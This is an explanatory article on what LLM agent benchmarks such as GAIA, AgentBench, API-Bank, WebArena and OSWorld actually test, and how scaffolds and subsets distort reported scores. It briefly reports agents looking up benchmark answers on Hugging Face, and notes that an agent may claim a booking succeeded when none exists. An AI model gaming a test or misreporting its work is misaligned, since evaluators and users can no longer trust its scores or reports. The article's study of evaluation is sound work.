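# What LLM agent benchmarks test: browsers, files, phones, images, audio and video

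## How an agent benchmark works and what coverage means

An agent benchmark measures how often a language model can complete tasks on a computer. It consists of the tasks and the software that runs and marks them. An agent is a language model that chooses an action, such as a web search or a click, reads the result, and chooses again until it finishes or runs out of time. GAIA, AgentBench and *API-Bank* (2023) are three early, well-known agent benchmarks. Developers usually report a success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completed.

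A benchmark's coverage is the set of input types and systems that its tasks involve. An agent's success rate applies only to the kinds of task it was tested on. If every task takes place on a web page, the rate doesn't show whether the same agent can act on a voicemail or set an alarm on an iPhone. Coverage is rarely clear from a benchmark's name, because the same task can be given to a model in several forms, and each form tests something different.

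### The parts of a benchmark

A good running example is adding an entry to a phone's calendar, one of the 116 tasks in *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024). The tasks use an emulated Android phone, a software copy of a phone that runs on an ordinary computer.

The task is a written instruction plus a starting state. Here the instruction is to create an event in the Simple Calendar Pro app with a particular date, hour, title, description and duration. The benchmark's code picks those details at random.

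The environment is the phone, with its apps and everything stored in them. Before each run, the code sets the clock to 15 October 2023 at 15:34 UTC and puts the apps into a known state. Without that reset, changes left over from one run could make the next one easier or harder. Each platform needs its own reset method. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) restores a saved snapshot of a virtual machine for Linux and clones a simulator for iOS.

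At each step, the agent receives an observation, which in AndroidWorld is a screenshot and a text list of the elements on the screen. The agent's action space is the set of actions it can take. In AndroidWorld, these are tapping, long-pressing, typing, scrolling, opening an app, going back, and reporting that the task is complete or impossible.

Benchmarks also limit the number of steps an agent can take. Rawles and colleagues typically set the limit at twice the number of steps that human annotators needed. The right limit depends on the interface. A single function call may create an event that would otherwise take a dozen taps, so ten steps could be plenty for an agent that calls functions but too few for one that taps the screen. Some benchmarks limit time as well as, or instead of, steps; *OmniStepBench* (2026) sets a time limit for every task.

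Last comes the scorer. For the calendar task it is a short piece of code, `event_exists(event)`, which checks whether the right event is there. The route does not matter. Shen and colleagues write the same rule as

R(τ) = g(s_T)

where τ is the whole run of observations and actions, s_T is the state of the environment at the end, and g is the task's own checking code. Only the end state appears on the right-hand side, so an agent that wanders and backtracks before it gets there scores the same as one that goes straight to the goal.

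Scorers differ in how they treat partly finished work. One AndroidWorld task is to turn on Wi-Fi and open an app, and the scorer averages the two checks, so an agent that does only one gets half the marks. *OmniStepBench* is stricter about output files. It gives each required file a 1 if the file exists and passes its validity check, and a 0 otherwise, then multiplies the values, so one missing file out of five makes the product zero. An agent that nearly finishes many tasks will score far higher under averaging than under multiplication.

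### The model, the scaffold and the tool call

A language model produces only text. To click on something, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names an action and its details, and other software carries it out. In an example from Anthropic's developer guide *Computer use tool*, the model writes `left_click` with the coordinate `[512, 742]` and then requests a new screenshot. The developer's application performs both actions and sends back the results. Google documents the same loop for its Gemini models, but there the outside code also converts the model's coordinates from a standard scale to the size of the screen.

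This surrounding software, called the scaffold, supplies the model's tools, prompts and memory, and often its step limit. An agent's score therefore measures the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states explicitly. Rawles and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo in two scaffolds, and it completed clearly fewer of the Android tasks in the simpler one, which lacked written guidelines and a review after each action. When two groups report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, the scaffold is the first thing to check.

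Newer benchmarks try to keep their components separate. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) treats the task specification, the agent and the environment as three interchangeable parts, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) runs the agent and the computer it operates in separate sandboxes, so the same agent can run on different benchmarks without changes.

The scaffold also affects coverage, because it can change the form of the input before the model receives it. In text conversion, the scaffold might transcribe a recording so that the model reads the transcript. With native input, the model receives the audio itself.

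### Modality and platform

Modality is the form in which information arrives: text, image, audio or video. Platform is the system that the agent acts on: a browser, a desktop operating system, Android, iOS, or a bare set of functions. A "channel" is any one modality or platform. Modalities are not interchangeable. Images carry appearance and spatial cues, while audio and video show events and change over time (Chen, Yang and colleagues, *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, 2026).

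Platform and modality are separate, and a task on a phone may involve no pictures. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) describes two ways for agents to use apps that Google is building into Android. An agent can call an app's functions directly if the app exposes them, and can operate the ordinary screen if it doesn't. An agent described as "tested on Android" could have been tested either way.

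Having both is useful. A graphical interface reaches most software, whereas a given app may have no functions or may not give outsiders access to them, as Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents*. But clicks are less precise than function calls. A function takes exact arguments, while according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), what a click does depends on which window has focus, on timing, on layout and on application state that the screen may not show.

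### One calendar entry through three interfaces

Suppose the event is "Birthday party", on Wednesday 25 October 2023 at 18:00, for one hour.

Through functions, the job can be a single line. Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions* has an example function for exactly this purpose, and the agent would write something like:

`createCalendarEvent(title="Birthday party", startDateTime="2023-10-25T18:00")`

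The calendar function in *API-Bank*, AddAgenda, takes content, time and location, according to the list in *CodeNav* (2024). To use it, the agent has to pick it from a list of functions, turn the user's words into a date in the right format, and fill in every field. The agent doesn't need to know what the calendar looks like. The function also limits what the task can be. AddAgenda has no field for length, so no agent could use it to make a party last an hour.

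The second interface is the accessibility tree, a structured text list of the buttons, fields and labels on a screen. Operating systems and browsers produce it for screen readers and other assistive technology. An entry may give an element's role, name, value, state, supported actions and position, according to *Tactile* (2026). A simplified, invented fragment for the calendar's event form might look like this:

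```
[7]   text field   "Title"        empty, focused
[8]   button       "October 15"   clickable
[9]   button       "16:00"        clickable
[12]  button       "Save"         clickable
```

To change the date, the agent writes `{"action_type": "click", "index": 8}`. It now has to plan a sequence of steps, infer that a button labelled with today's date opens a date picker, remember which details it has already entered, and check that the event was saved. It still does not need to see anything, but it depends on the list being complete. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) warns that applications control what they expose, so content a person can plainly see may be missing. If the app exposed its whole month grid as one unlabelled item, an agent with only the list could not pick the 25th.

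In the third, screen-only setting, the agent gets a screenshot and must work out where to tap, as in `{"action_type": "click", "x": 540, "y": 1310}`. AndroidWorld's screenshots are 1080 pixels wide and 2400 high. If a month grid fills the width, each of its seven columns is about 154 pixels across, and a tap more than 77 pixels left or right of the centre of the 25th selects the 24th or the 26th. The agent must also recognise icons that have no text and notice when a tap has had no effect. Difficulty also depends on the platform. Shen and colleagues note that a calendar update which is straightforward in a desktop dialog may require picker wheels and an on-screen keyboard on a phone.

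Mixed forms blur these labels. The main agent in Rawles and colleagues' experiments received screenshots with a numbered box around each element, drawn from the accessibility tree. It used images but could select an element by its number instead of estimating its position. Agents relied on such overlays until about two years ago, according to *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026); current models write the coordinates as ordinary text.

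Shen and colleagues chose screen-only observation for their main results because every platform can produce a screenshot. Windows, macOS, Ubuntu, Android and iOS each build their accessibility trees with different software, and the trees differ in completeness and noise, so comparing platforms through trees would partly compare the trees themselves. The choice seems right for their purpose, but their results are little evidence of how an agent performs when it gets functions or trees in real use. *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark of small grid-world tasks, states the general caveat that it evaluates decisions given a particular observation format, not intelligence independent of format. Aggarwal and Welleck isolated the effect of the interface by giving the same model the same tasks and underlying operations, once through a screen and once through text functions.

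### Recorded screens, live systems, and what the agent changes

An interactive environment is a running system whose state changes when the agent acts. The alternative is a fixed set of recorded screens. A person performs the task once, the researchers save every screen and action, and the agent is tested on predicting the person's next action from each saved screen.

Recordings are easy to reuse and can cover many apps. The recorded dataset AndroidControl includes 833, compared with 20 in the live AndroidWorld. But Rawles and colleagues object that matching a demonstration can mislead, since most tasks have several correct routes. If the person opened the event form with the plus button and the agent long-presses the day instead, a strict comparison marks the agent wrong. Recordings can also make an agent look better than it is, because after a bad tap the test moves on to the next saved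 screen and the agent never has to notice the mistake or recover from it. Recorded screens can show that an agent recognises controls, but they are weak evidence that it can finish a job.

Even on a live system, reading a page is a different task from changing something on it. To find a shop's opening hours, the agent only has to return an answer, which a scorer can compare with the correct one. The agent might have got that answer from a search snippet or its training data without opening the page. To place an order, the agent has to operate the site, and the scorer has to check whether the order went through. According to Anthropic, WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, checks that the order exists in the site's own records, not just that a confirmation page appeared. The scorer can't rely on the agent's closing message, because the agent may report that a flight is booked when the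 database holds no reservation.

### Four degrees of coverage

A benchmark's description may list "audio" because some tasks come with sound files, but an agent may not need to hear them. There are four degrees of need, illustrated here with everyday examples involving sound.

| Degree | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The channel plays no part in the task | Booking a restaurant table through a web form |
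| Present but avoidable | The channel is there, but the agent can succeed without it | Finding the amount of sugar in a cooking video when the full recipe is printed underneath |
| Needed but usable after text conversion | The agent needs the content, and a text version carries enough of it | Noting the new appointment time that a dentist's office left on voicemail |
| Needed as native input | The model must receive the medium itself, because the text version loses what matters | Telling which of two recorded pianos is out of tune |

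The degree applies to one task and one channel, so a single benchmark can contain all four degrees. It also depends on what else the agent receives. On AndroidWorld in 2024, Rawles and colleagues found that adding screenshots to the accessibility tree generally did not beat the tree alone, so the image was present but avoidable for much of that benchmark. This result is an average over the agents of that time and does not show that every task could be solved without screenshots. On a second set of tasks, where the trees were often incomplete, screenshots helped GPT-4 Turbo and hurt Gemini 1.5 Pro, so their effect evidently depended partly on the model.

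Whether a task needs native input depends on the tool used to convert that input to text. An ordinary transcript of the two pianos is useless, but a tool that measured the pitch of each note would give a text-only model enough information. In practice, "needed as native input" means that the usual conversions, such as transcription and captioning, are not enough for the task. A benchmark's paper should list the conversions that were tried.

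The scale for platforms is coarser because text conversion has no direct counterpart there. A platform is absent, avoidable or needed. For example, an agent with a command line could complete a desktop spreadsheet task by editing the file directly, so the task may not test whether the agent can operate a spreadsheet program. Shen and colleagues prevent this in their main desktop interface. The agent can send mouse and keyboard commands, but the sandbox blocks the Python modules that would let it run shell commands or edit files directly.

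## What GAIA, AgentBench and API-Bank cover and omit

Applying the four degrees of coverage to a whole benchmark requires going through its tasks, not just reading its abstract. GAIA's abstract lists "multi-modality handling" among the abilities that its questions require, which could mean a single photograph or hours of film. AgentBench has an environment called Operating System, but it doesn't show the agent a desktop. API-Bank has functions called ImageCaption and SpeechRecognition, but the model under test receives no images or audio.

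### How to audit a benchmark

None of the audit's four steps is difficult, but at five minutes a question, auditing the 165 GAIA questions with public answers would take about 14 hours.

1. Read the task files and the tool list. The task files show what the agent starts with, and the tool list shows what it can do with it. A benchmark may supply a recording and no way of playing it, or offer a speech function that no task ever calls. Write down the version as well, because task counts can change between a paper's first draft and its last.
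2. Code every task by the four degrees, separately for each channel. Most tasks get several codes. A question about a photographed receipt and a shop's website needs the web, and it needs the image in a form that survives text conversion. It involves no audio.
3. Count the tasks in each channel, keeping "needed" apart from "present but avoidable". The counts will add up to more than the number of tasks, since one task can need both a file and a browser. Check, too, how the benchmark combines its parts into a headline score, because a channel with few tasks can carry a lot of weight.
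4. Look for other ways to solve each task. The model may remember the answer, a search result may print it, or a few lines of code may replace the program that the task seems to call for. Each shortcut moves a task down from "needed" to "avoidable".

The direct way to test whether a task needs an input is to remove the input and run the task again. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) describes an automated method for judging whether each question in a benchmark depends on its image. For the human-labelled set used to check that method, three annotators first answer each question with the image, and the question is kept only if most of them get it right. This filters out broken questions, which nobody can answer with or without the image and which could otherwise be mistaken for questions that need it.

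### GAIA

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions for general-purpose assistants. Each has one short correct answer, which can be a number, a few words or a list. A scorer compares the agent's answer with the correct one and allows only small differences in format. The questions are in text, and some come with a file. GAIA does not prescribe tools, so whoever runs it decides whether the agent gets a browser, a transcription tool or a model that can process images.

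Three of the published sample questions show how tasks are coded. One attaches an Excel file of a fast-food chain's sales and asks for the total from food, excluding drinks. GPT-4 answered it by writing a short Python program that loaded the file and added up five columns. The task doesn't cover desktop use because it required reading the file but not using a spreadsheet program.

Another GAIA question shows a picture of a pint of ice cream and asks how far its butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard, as Wikipedia reported it in 2020. Answering it requires both the web and the picture. If the relevant figures are printed on the package, though, text-recognition software would extract them, and an agent could work from that text instead of the image.

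A harder question has no attached file. The agent has to find NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, where one of two astronauts appears much smaller than the other, and answer a question about the smaller-looking astronaut's training group. Anyone who counted only attachments would code this as a text question, even though the obvious way to answer it is to look at the photograph. The agent could avoid the image if NASA's explanation below it makes clear who looks smaller.

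Mialon and colleagues' own breakdown of GAIA sorts the tools that annotators reported using into web browsing, multi-modality, coding, and reading diverse file types. A leftover category covers what a plain language model can already do, such as translating German or checking spelling. "Multi-modality" combines image recognition, speech-to-text and video recognition, so the chart of capabilities doesn't show how many questions involve sound. Google Street View counts as both web browsing and multi-modality. Mialon and colleagues call the categories indications, not a perfect typology.

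For attached files, the dataset gives a finer answer. According to the official GAIA leaderboard page, the questions are in a file called `metadata.jsonl`, and the field `file_name` identifies any attachment. A few lines of Python count the attachments by type:

```
import json
from collections import Counter
from pathlib import Path

rows = [json.loads(line) for line in open("metadata.jsonl")]
print(Counter(Path(r["file_name"]).suffix or "none" for r in rows))
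```

The count is only a starting point for the audit, because a PDF may contain plain text or a scanned photograph. The count also omits everything the agent has to find online, which could include video, since the annotators' tools included access to YouTube.

Mialon and colleagues state that some GAIA questions require images, videos or audio. They mention finding a piece of information in a small audio file as a task that could help people with physical impairments. Annotators reported a speech-to-text tool among the tools they used. A transcript is probably enough to answer a question about what somebody said, so that audio belongs in the "usable after text conversion" group. Someone would have to listen to each recording to tell how many questions need the sound itself.

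GAIA requires agents to read websites but not to change anything on them. It requires no website actions beyond clicks and excludes actions such as uploading a file, posting a comment or booking a meeting, because testing these on real sites without spamming them needs care. No task takes place on a phone. The answers come from web pages, attached documents or, as in a small puzzle, the question itself.

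### Why models without tools scored on questions that needed tools

In 2023, GPT-4 without plugins could not open files or browse the web. It still correctly answered some Level 1 questions labelled as needing web browsing, and models without tools also scored above zero on questions labelled as needing files or other media.

Mialon and colleagues give two explanations. For web browsing, the model had mostly memorised the facts it was supposed to look up. The final answer was not meant to appear in plain text on the internet, but the model could work it out by combining facts that were often well known. The questions involving files and media could be solved in a way the annotators had not used.

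Both explanations follow from how the labels were made. Each label records how one person solved the task. If an annotator opened a browser to check the date of a battle, the question was labeled as web browsing, even though many people and most language models already know the date. The audit has a fourth step because these labels show what a task can involve but not what it requires.

The training data of a 2026 model includes pages that did not exist in 2023, possibly including discussions of GAIA, so the model may answer from memory a question that needed the web three years ago. Changes to the web can also make a question impossible to answer. Mialon and colleagues expected both problems and suggested removing broken questions each year.

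### Errors in published comparison tables

Papers that introduce a benchmark usually include a table comparing it with earlier ones, with a tick or cross for each feature. These tables can be wrong, but people copy them because they are convenient.

*OmniGAIA* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of tasks that combine sound with images or video. Its comparison table, which according to the caption shows the modalities each benchmark supports, gives GAIA a tick for images and crosses for audio and video. By that definition the crosses are wrong, since GAIA's own paper says it includes both. Li and colleagues may have meant that audio and video play only a minor part in GAIA, which would be a fair point, but a cross means that GAIA doesn't support them at all.

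A column with even a rough count of the tasks that need each channel would be clearer than crosses or ticks. A cross for audio suggests that no GAIA task needs it, while a tick would put GAIA level with a benchmark in which every task includes audio.

Labels for whole benchmarks have a similar problem. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which ran nine benchmarks under one system, classifies GAIA as web navigation and describes it as combining web search with reasoning. That fits much of GAIA but leaves out the spreadsheets, photographs and recordings, and "navigation" may suggest the forms and bookings that GAIA deliberately avoids.

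GAIA scores also get misreported. *KAIJU* (2026), a paper on software for running an agent's tool calls, compares its results with scores for GPT-4 with plugins, listed as 47% on Level 1 and 15% on Level 2. Mialon and colleagues reported that GPT-4 did not exceed 30% on Level 1, the easiest level, even with tools. Their figure for all levels together was 15%, so the Level 2 score in *KAIJU* may be the overall score. The original paper is the safer source for a 2023 baseline.

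### "GAIA" on 103 questions

Many papers report a score for "GAIA" even though they leave out the questions with images, audio or other media. They usually use 103 of the 165 questions with public answers.

*Exploring Information Seeking Agent Consolidation* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains separate agents to search the web, read documents and query a local knowledge base, then merges them into one. Its description of the benchmarks states that it used the 103-question text-only subset of GAIA, but the column in its results table is labelled only "GAIA". A reader who goes straight to the results will take the best separate agent's 68.93% as a score on the whole benchmark.

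The reported 68.93% is 71 correct answers out of 103. From that figure alone, the agent's score on the full public set of 165 questions could be anywhere from 43.0% (71/165), if it got all 62 omitted questions wrong, to 80.6% (133/165), if it got them all right. A text-only agent with no image or speech tool would probably score near the bottom of that range, but not right at the bottom, because some media questions can be answered without using the media.

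GAIA's text-only subset is a reasonable test of searching and reasoning for a model that accepts only text. Labeling its scores simply "GAIA" is misleading, though, because the subset leaves out the questions that test more than text.

Not every "text-only" subset has the same 103 questions. *KAIJU* uses 127, having excluded 38 of the 165 as needing multimodal input. The difference may arise because some papers drop only questions with an attachment, while others also drop those that lead to a picture or video online, like the NASA question. *KAIJU*'s exclusions barely change the mix of difficulty levels. In both the full public set and *KAIJU*'s subset, about a third of the questions are Level 1, half are Level 2 and a seventh are Level 3. *Agent KB* (2025) gives the full set as 53, 86 and 26 questions at those levels, and *KAIJU* keeps 42, 66 and 19.

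*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses a still smaller set, 27 Level 1 questions, to test a method for measuring uncertainty. One question is a set of instructions whose only correct response is the word "Guava", and it involves no web page, file, image or sound. Twenty-seven questions may be enough to demonstrate the method, but they can't represent GAIA's coverage.

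Measuring how leaving out the media questions affects scores would require running the same agent on both the 103-question subset and the full 165. Scores from different sources can't isolate that effect. Wizwand's *General AI Assistant on GAIA text-only*, which collects published results, lists GPT-5 at high reasoning effort at 76.4% in March 2026. *GAIA Benchmark*, the results page of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, lists GPT-5 at medium effort at 62.80% on all 165 questions. The gap of nearly 14 points is in the expected direction, but the reasoning effort differs and the scaffolds probably do too, so the media questions may account for all of it or very little.

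### Where GAIA scores stand in 2026

In 2023, GPT-4 with plugins averaged 15% on GAIA, and human annotators averaged 92%. By mid-2025, good agents answered around two thirds of the public questions. *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025) reports 64.24% for OpenHands-Versa, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against 46% to 58% for three multi-agent systems. The best result on *GAIA Benchmark* is 64.85%, with Claude Opus 4. *Robustness on GAIA*, a related Princeton page, listed an agent at 74.7% by June 2026.

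On the official leaderboard, which scores agents on questions with private answers, an entry dated 3 June 2026 reached 93.36%, above the human annotators' 92%. It got 97.85% on Level 1 and 87.76% on Level 3, where GPT-4 had scored zero. The system combines four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The maintainers have closed the leaderboard for the public questions because it was "no longer informative". GAIA has little room left to separate the best agents by accuracy, though some may still differ in cost or speed.

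The choice of scaffold can change a GAIA score greatly. *GAIA Benchmark* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at high reasoning effort with 64.24% in one scaffold and 35.76% in another, on the same 165 questions. It lists GPT-4.1 in two scaffolds, with about 50% in each. In *KAIJU*, GPT-4.1 as the reasoning model gets at most 15.7%, on a text-only subset. The paper attributes most failures to format, because the system wrote out explanations where GAIA requires a bare name or number. That score is therefore mostly evidence of how the system presents its answers and shouldn't be read as a measure of web search.

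The scaffold can also hide a model's inability to process some types of input. *GAIA Benchmark* notes that an agent may pass images to a secondary model such as GPT-4o. DeepSeek V3, which accepts only text, scores 36.36% on the full public set. If it answered any image questions correctly, it either used a text conversion of the image or found the answer without the image, and the overall score doesn't show which.

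Results on the private questions are also preferable because GAIA's public questions and answers are on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, where an agent with web access can reach them. An agent could find the answer to an audio question there without processing the audio. Kapoor and colleagues examined the logs of agents on four other benchmarks and found that some agents had searched Hugging Face for the benchmark and looked up the answer. Their log analysis didn't include GAIA, so it doesn't prove that agents cheated there.

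According to Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, the newer Gaia2 benchmark tests agents in an environment that changes while they work, with ambiguous requests and time limits. Despite its name, it is not an updated set of GAIA questions, so scores on the two benchmarks are not interchangeable.

### AgentBench

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) contains eight environments, some new and some adapted from earlier work. All eight are designed for models that accept only text. Earlier agent benchmarks often used simulators with pictures, so most language models of the time could not be tested on them. The test set has 1,091 items.

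| Environment | Test items | What the agent works with |
|---|---:|---|
| Operating System | 144 | A Linux command line |
| Database | 300 | SQL, the standard language for querying databases |
| Knowledge Graph | 150 | Functions for querying a large store of linked facts |
| Digital Card Game | 20 | A turn-based battle between teams of fish |
| Lateral Thinking Puzzles | 50 | A host program that answers "yes", "no" or "irrelevant" |
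| House-Holding | 50 | A text game about chores in a home |
| Web Shopping | 200 | A simulated online shop |
| Web Browsing | 177 | Tasks from Mind2Web, a dataset of recorded browsing |

The code environments at the top of the table account for 594 items, or 54% of the total. The games have 120 items (11%), and the two web environments have 377 (35%).

"Operating System" is the name most likely to mislead, because the tasks involve no windows, icons or mouse. The agent types commands into bash, a standard command-line program, on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. In one sample task, it must count the users whose home directories are outside `/home`. In another, it must make all files in a directory read-only, except the user's own. Passing all 144 items would not show that an agent can find the Save button in a word processor. The tasks do cover files, but mainly managing them on a disk rather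 than working with their contents, such as reading a contract in a PDF or correcting a chart in a presentation.

The House-Holding task in AgentBench is also text-only. Given a goal such as "Put a pan on the dining table", the agent reads a description of the room and writes the action it wants to take. The task therefore doesn't test vision, even when the model can process images.

AgentBench covers the web with two environments. In Web Shopping, the agent searches for, views and chooses products in a working simulation. In Web Browsing, it clicks, selects and types on pages from many kinds of site, but the main measure is the success rate for individual steps. An agent that gets nine of ten steps right scores 90% on that measure, even if the step it missed would have placed the order. Both environments present pages as text, so neither tests whether an agent can navigate a page from a screenshot.

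Counting items gives only part of the picture, because AgentBench's overall score doesn't treat items equally. Liu and colleagues first divide a model's score in each environment by the average score of all the models they tested, then take the mean across the eight environments:

overall score = (1/8) × Σ (s_e / a_e)

Here s_e is the model's score in environment e, and a_e is the average score for that environment in the 2023 tests. The averages were 30.7 for Web Shopping and 3.5 for Lateral Thinking Puzzles. Ten extra points on the puzzles therefore raise the overall score almost nine times as much as ten extra points on shopping, although shopping has four times as many items. Dividing by the average keeps easy environments with high scores from dominating the mean. But the two web scores are a better measure of how well a model uses the web than the total is.

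AgentBench was a sensible design in 2023, and Liu and colleagues were open about the fact that it was for text-only models. But its coverage is now dated because it doesn't test the abilities specific to agents that work from screenshots or listen to speech.

### API-Bank

In API-Bank, the agent talks with a user and calls functions, as in the calendar example earlier. There are no web pages or screens. The final version has 73 functions and 314 dialogues containing 753 calls. An earlier draft has 53 functions, 264 dialogues and 568 calls, and both sets of figures are cited. The draft's table by difficulty level lists 214, 50 and 8 dialogues, which makes 272. The 264 in the abstract evidently leaves out the eight planning scenarios, though their calls are included in the 568.

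The 73 functions are mostly for office and household use. Twenty-two find or process information, 19 manage schedules, eight deal with health, seven manage accounts, six control smart-home devices, six handle finance, and five serve other purposes. In the easiest tasks, the model is given descriptions of the functions and must call the right one with the right details. In harder tasks, it must first search for a suitable function, and in the hardest, it must also plan a series of calls.

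API-Bank includes functions such as SearchEngine and Wiki, but it fixes the search results in advance so that every model gets the same ones. This makes the test repeatable, unlike GAIA's tests on the live web, but the agent never opens a page, deals with a cookie notice or encounters a site that has moved. API-Bank therefore tests whether a model searches when it should and writes the call correctly, but not whether it can browse.

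API-Bank's dialogues are also recordings, at least for the tasks below the planning level. CAMEL-AI, an open-source project for building agents, has published an adaptation of API-Bank's evaluator. For each call in a saved dialogue, this program gives the model everything that came before, takes its next call, and compares the result with the correct one. It then uses the *saved* history for the next call, so, as with recorded screens, a mistake doesn't affect what follows.

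The function list does include ImageCaption and SpeechRecognition, but both return text, either a caption or a transcript. *API-Bank* presents them as other AI models that the language model can use by knowing their inputs and outputs, without knowing how they work. CAMEL-AI's code converts the result of every function to a text string before adding it to the conversation. The final version also has a function that makes an image from a description, but under that code the model would not see the image either.

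The benchmark includes the conversion of images and audio to text, so a model that can't process either directly is at no disadvantage. Images and audio therefore reach the third degree at most: needed, but usable after conversion to text. A dialogue reaches that degree only if it calls one of these functions. Each saved call includes the function's name, so these dialogues could be counted from the dialogue files. None of the 53 functions in the draft's list handles video.

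PlayMusic is the function most likely to lead to a wrong entry in a comparison table. It uses a feature of macOS and iOS that opens apps through special links, and the draft describes it under the heading "Operation System". During evaluation, however, the function only turns a song title into a link and returns the link as text, without using a phone or Mac or playing any music. A correct call shows that the model can fill in a song title, which is little evidence that it can use an iPhone.

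### The three benchmarks compared

The table below applies the audit to each benchmark as published. For GAIA, the entries for files and media are based on the benchmark's own descriptions and sample questions. Running GAIA without those inputs could still move some questions to "avoidable".

| Channel | GAIA | AgentBench | API-Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Needed for many questions; reading and clicking only | Needed for 377 of 1,091 items; pages presented as text | Absent; search functions return fixed results |
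| Files | Needed for some questions; code can often read them | Needed for some of the 144 command-line items | No direct access; one function answers questions about documents |
| Desktop | Absent | Absent; "Operating System" is a command line | Absent |
| Android | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| iOS | Absent | Absent | Absent; PlayMusic only returns a link |
| Images | Needed for some questions; text conversion is enough for at least part of them | Absent | Text only, through a caption function |
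| Audio | Needed for some questions; a transcript is probably enough for speech | Absent | Text only, through a speech-recognition function |
| Video | Needed for some questions; degree varies by question | Absent | Absent from the draft's function list |

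## Browsers, desktop computers and files

Later benchmarks test web and desktop use in much more depth than GAIA, AgentBench and API-Bank, though an agent can still complete many of the newer tasks without a browser or a mouse.

### Three tests of web ability

Finding a fact online, operating a website and handling live sites are separate skills, and a high score on one is weak evidence of ability in the others.

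BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether an agent can find facts on the web. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. One published example asks for a conference paper, identified only by a range of years and the universities where two of its authors studied. A language model compares the agent's final answer with the correct one. An agent can do the tasks without a browser, using one function that searches and another that returns the text of a page. No task involves logging in, paying, uploading or changing anything on a site.

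The best models now answer about nine in ten BrowseComp questions. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists that model at 91.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 90.8%. A table that R&D World (2026) compiled from developers' documents in June lists Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents. Using a team raised the score by 5.3 points, while GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 are only 0.7 points apart, so small differences between models on BrowseComp mean little unless the models use the same scaffold.

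WebArena tests how well an agent operates websites. Its 812 tasks run on the benchmark's own copies of several kinds of site, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. Some tasks require the agent to find information, and others require it to change something, such as a setting or a post. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scorer combines checks on the agent's answer, the web address it ends on and the state of the site. Two offshoots, VisualWebArena and VideoWebArena, add pictures and video respectively.

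Because the sites are copies, an agent can place an order without anyone paying, and every run can start from the same state. The copies also remove some of the real web's difficulties. The agent starts signed in, no bank asks it to confirm a payment, and no site blocks it as a suspected robot. The standard actions don't include uploading a file. When WebArena appeared in 2023, the best GPT-4 agent completed about 14% of the tasks, compared with about 78% for people.

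Online-Mind2Web, from 2025, tests agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites. An outsider can't query an airline's database to see what the agent did, so a language model reads the agent's actions and screenshots and judges whether it succeeded. A test that made a purchase would charge a real card on every run, and one that logged in would need a real account, so tasks on live sites tend to involve searching, filtering and filling in forms, and to stop before a purchase or other commitment. OpenAI's Operator agent had the highest success rate in the 2025 tests, at about 61%.

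Those WebArena and Online-Mind2Web scores are too old to describe current models. OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra include a score for BrowseComp but none for operating websites. On the same page, OpenAI reports that the model, with an updated scaffold, completes tasks on "Mind2Web" 1.9 times as fast as its predecessor. It doesn't say whether the pages were recorded or live, and it gives no success rate, which can't be inferred from speed.

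Tasks on live sites also break over time. Dong and colleagues examined 23 failed runs from AssistantBench, which asks questions about the open web, and attributed five of the failures to broken tasks. In one, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and then a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out, from another. Whether that should count against the agent depends on what the score is for. A company that wants an agent to work on today's web needs to know how often it gets blocked, but a copied site is better for comparing two models because both face the same obstacles.

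### How a desktop task is set up and checked

OSWorld, which XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released in 2024, is the best-known desktop benchmark. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes each task as an instruction, a saved virtual machine and a script that inspects the machine at the end. The virtual machine runs Ubuntu and open-source programs such as the office suite LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP.

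In one task, the agent has to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. The virtual machine starts with the spreadsheet open in LibreOffice Calc. The agent sees the screen, and perhaps the accessibility tree, and sends mouse and keyboard commands until it declares the job finished. A checking script for a task like this can then open the saved file and compare its cells with those in a reference file. The score depends only on the end state, as in AndroidWorld's calendar task.

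About 8% of OSWorld tasks require something the software can't do, according to a 2025 analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, and an agent passes them by reporting this. The share varies by program. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a paper on a model trained to operate computers, lists 9 of the 26 tasks in GIMP, an image editor, as impossible. An agent that reported all 26 as impossible would score 35% on image editing.

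OSWorld's size also varies between papers. The original has 369 tasks, but eight use Google Drive and often fail to start. XLANG Lab allows evaluators to leave these out, according to its *OSWorld* page, which gives Epoch AI's total of 361. *Qwen-CUA* uses a suite of 360. These differences are too small to matter much, but changes to the tasks matter more. XLANG Lab revised most of the instructions and checking scripts in July 2025 and named the new version OSWorld-Verified. By the time of Epoch AI's analysis, the lab had changed about another 10% of the instructions. Part of any improvement in scores since 2024 may therefore come from repaired tasks.

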